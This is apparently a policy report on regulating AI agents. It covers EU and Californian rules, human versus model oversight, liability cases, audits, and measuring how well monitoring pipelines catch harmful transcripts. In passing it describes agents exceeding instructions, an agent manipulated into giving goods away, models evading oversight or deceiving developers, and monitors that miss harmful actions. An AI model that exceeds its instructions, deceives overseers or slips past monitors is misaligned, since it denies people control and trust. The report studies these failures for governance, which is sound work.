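Even after these duties take effect, they may not apply to most agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain that a system counts as high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The duties would normally cover an agent that screens job applications for the web shop, but not one that pays its suppliers.

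In one example, Anthropic had an agent run a vending machine in its office. The agent lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. Performance improved a lot with better models and tools, and with a second agent as "CEO". But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, the same arrangement lost over $1,000, and the agent running the machine gave away a PlayStation 5. This is a small case of one model failing to supervise another, and it would almost certainly fall outside the high-risk rules.

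The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply whatever people use the models for. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail and includes monitoring after release, which Goemans and colleagues describe as a recent addition to governance that has concentrated on tests before release.

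SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

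However, the developer largely decides how demanding its plan is. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these large developers. The fine alone is little deterrent, but a company publicly found to have broken its own safety plan might lose much more in business.

The federal proposals would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger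 state laws.

### Whether a model can be the human in human oversight

A model cannot perform the oversight required by the EU's high-risk rules. Article 14 refers to oversight by "natural persons" (human beings). Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

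A model can still help human overseers. Suppose an employer's AI system rejects 2,000 job applications, a second model flags 60 of the rejections as doubtful, and a recruiter reviews those 60. The recruiter can correct mistakes among the 60 but won't see the other 1,940. It is unclear whether this counts as effective oversight, and no court can rule on the oversight duty until it takes effect. The employer's position would be stronger if the recruiter also read a random sample of the other rejections and had the power to suspend the system.

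European data protection law already gives companies a reason not to rely on a human who merely signs off on automated decisions. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have serious effects on a person. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, so adding a human signature may not take a decision outside the rules.

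Gardhouse and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the Act's approach to oversight fits poorly with systems built to work largely without people. An agent loses much of its benefit if a person has to understand and be able to stop everything it does. The person could instead focus on a few important decisions, but the law does not yet specify which ones.

### Who answers for the overseer's mistakes

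A model has no legal personality, so it cannot pay compensation or go to court. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. If the web shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund and an overseer model approves the refusal, the customer's claim would normally be against the shop. The shop might then try to recover the money from whoever sold it the overseer, depending on their contract.

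Suppliers may also be directly liable. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court let a claim proceed on the theory that a company that supplied AI tools for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product, so people can claim for certain kinds of damage without proving that the maker was careless. These rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

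In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that companies cannot excuse themselves by saying an agent's behaviour was unpredictable. After so many published incidents, a company ought to know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, even if it could not have foreseen exactly how. The same argument should apply to monitors, which are known to miss some harmful actions. A company that relies on one should expect misses and limit the damage they can do.

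Proving who was responsible is harder when agents from several organisations work together. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent to an identified person or company and checking its legal authority before it acts, but they have not yet tested this in practice. Courts may soon have to decide what counts as adequate protection. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The allegations include the attack on Hugging Face.

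### When the human overseer fails

A person required to oversee a system may still miss its mistakes. In Arizona in 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a woman crossing the road at night. Coglianese and Crum recount that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her. The driver, whose job was to take over if the system failed, was reportedly watching television on a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. People are bad at watching for rare events, so Uber had given the driver a job that many people would have done badly.

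In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the functions these policies give them. People often fail to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and explanations of how the algorithm works do not reliably help. Green thinks the policies can also do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and to blame front-line staff when it fails.

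Green would replace this promise with two requirements. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. These requirements could delay useful systems while leaving existing human decisions, which may be worse, untested. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for the same evidence about the current process.

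Green wrote about government algorithms, many of them simple scoring systems, but more recent evidence on agents is similar. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while the monitor stopped most of them. A rule requiring a human rather than a model to approve each command could therefore have made that system less safe. A better rule would require evidence that the whole arrangement catches serious mistakes, whether a person, a model or both do the checking. The law can still hold a person responsible for the result.

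### What an outside audit can add

An outside auditor can look at evidence that a company does not publish, such as how many of the cases its monitors flag reach a human reviewer. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues (January 2026), proposes that independent auditors with secure access to such evidence should verify developers' claims about safety and security and assess their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover the organisation as well as its models. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, from a limited audit over a fixed period to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company.

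A single audit can go out of date quickly. Dussert uses the term "compliance fiction" for the belief that a system which once passed an assessment still complies. The system's behaviour may change with a new model or a new kind of user, so an auditor needs continuing access or a right to return after important changes.

Another problem, Coglianese and Lazer warn, is that auditors have a reason to be lenient towards the companies that hire them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those in the ordinary system to report falsely that a plant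 met the pollution standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution.

This is unusually good evidence that the design of an audit matters. The findings about how auditors are paid and assigned should apply fairly well to AI, because the temptation to please a client is much the same. Repeating the measurements would be harder. A second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney, but auditors do not yet have an equally reliable way to measure whether a model deceives its developer. Few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier developer, and some may want other work from the companies they assess.

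### Telling a working control from a document

An auditor can test a control by following known bad cases all the way through it. Suppose an auditor secretly adds 100 synthetic transcripts of harmful behaviour to a company's normal traffic:

| Stage | Cases remaining |
|---|---|
| The monitor flags the transcript | 80 |
| An automatic filter passes it to a person | 60 |
| The reviewer recognises the problem | 45 |
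| Someone with authority acts in time | 36 |

The company could truthfully report that its monitor catches 80% of bad cases, but the control as a whole works only 36% of the time. Even a monitor that caught every case would raise this to at most 45% if the later stages performed as before. The regulator could also use this test to add a required result to a management-based rule, much as the USDA combined HACCP with limits on salmonella.

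The auditor can also check whether a plan affects what the company does. It could count how many causes of the company's last ten incidents were already in its risk assessment. It could also ask for examples of releases the company delayed or permissions it withdrew because of a warning. If there are none in several years, the company has either been very lucky or does not act on its warnings. Interviews with junior staff may also help, since Boeing employees knew about the pressure they were under long before Congress did.

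Companies can learn to pass these checks too. Reviewers might start to recognise synthetic transcripts, and managers might record trivial changes to a release as safety decisions. Auditors would need to vary their tests and look at raw records as well as the company's summaries.

### No results yet for AI

There is no good evidence that any of these rules has reduced harm from AI. The EU's high-risk duties have not taken effect, SB 53 is less than a year old, and nobody has compared incident rates between similar AI companies with and without such duties. Published safety plans would show only that companies had complied with the duty to publish them.

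Frontier developers will be particularly hard to study because there are so few. Suppose there are ten, each with a 20% chance of a serious incident in a year. The expected number of incidents is two, and a law that halved the risk would reduce it to one. But even if the law had no effect, there would be a 38% chance of one incident or none in a given year. Researchers would need many years of data to tell whether the law worked, and the models would change completely in that time.

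Companies that use AI are better to study because there are thousands of them. The EU's duties start in December 2027 for some systems and eight months later for others, so researchers could compare the two groups. However, the later group consists mainly of AI built into regulated products, so the groups will also differ in other ways. A regulator could get a clearer answer by choosing at random which companies to audit first and by starting to collect comparable incident reports before the duties apply.
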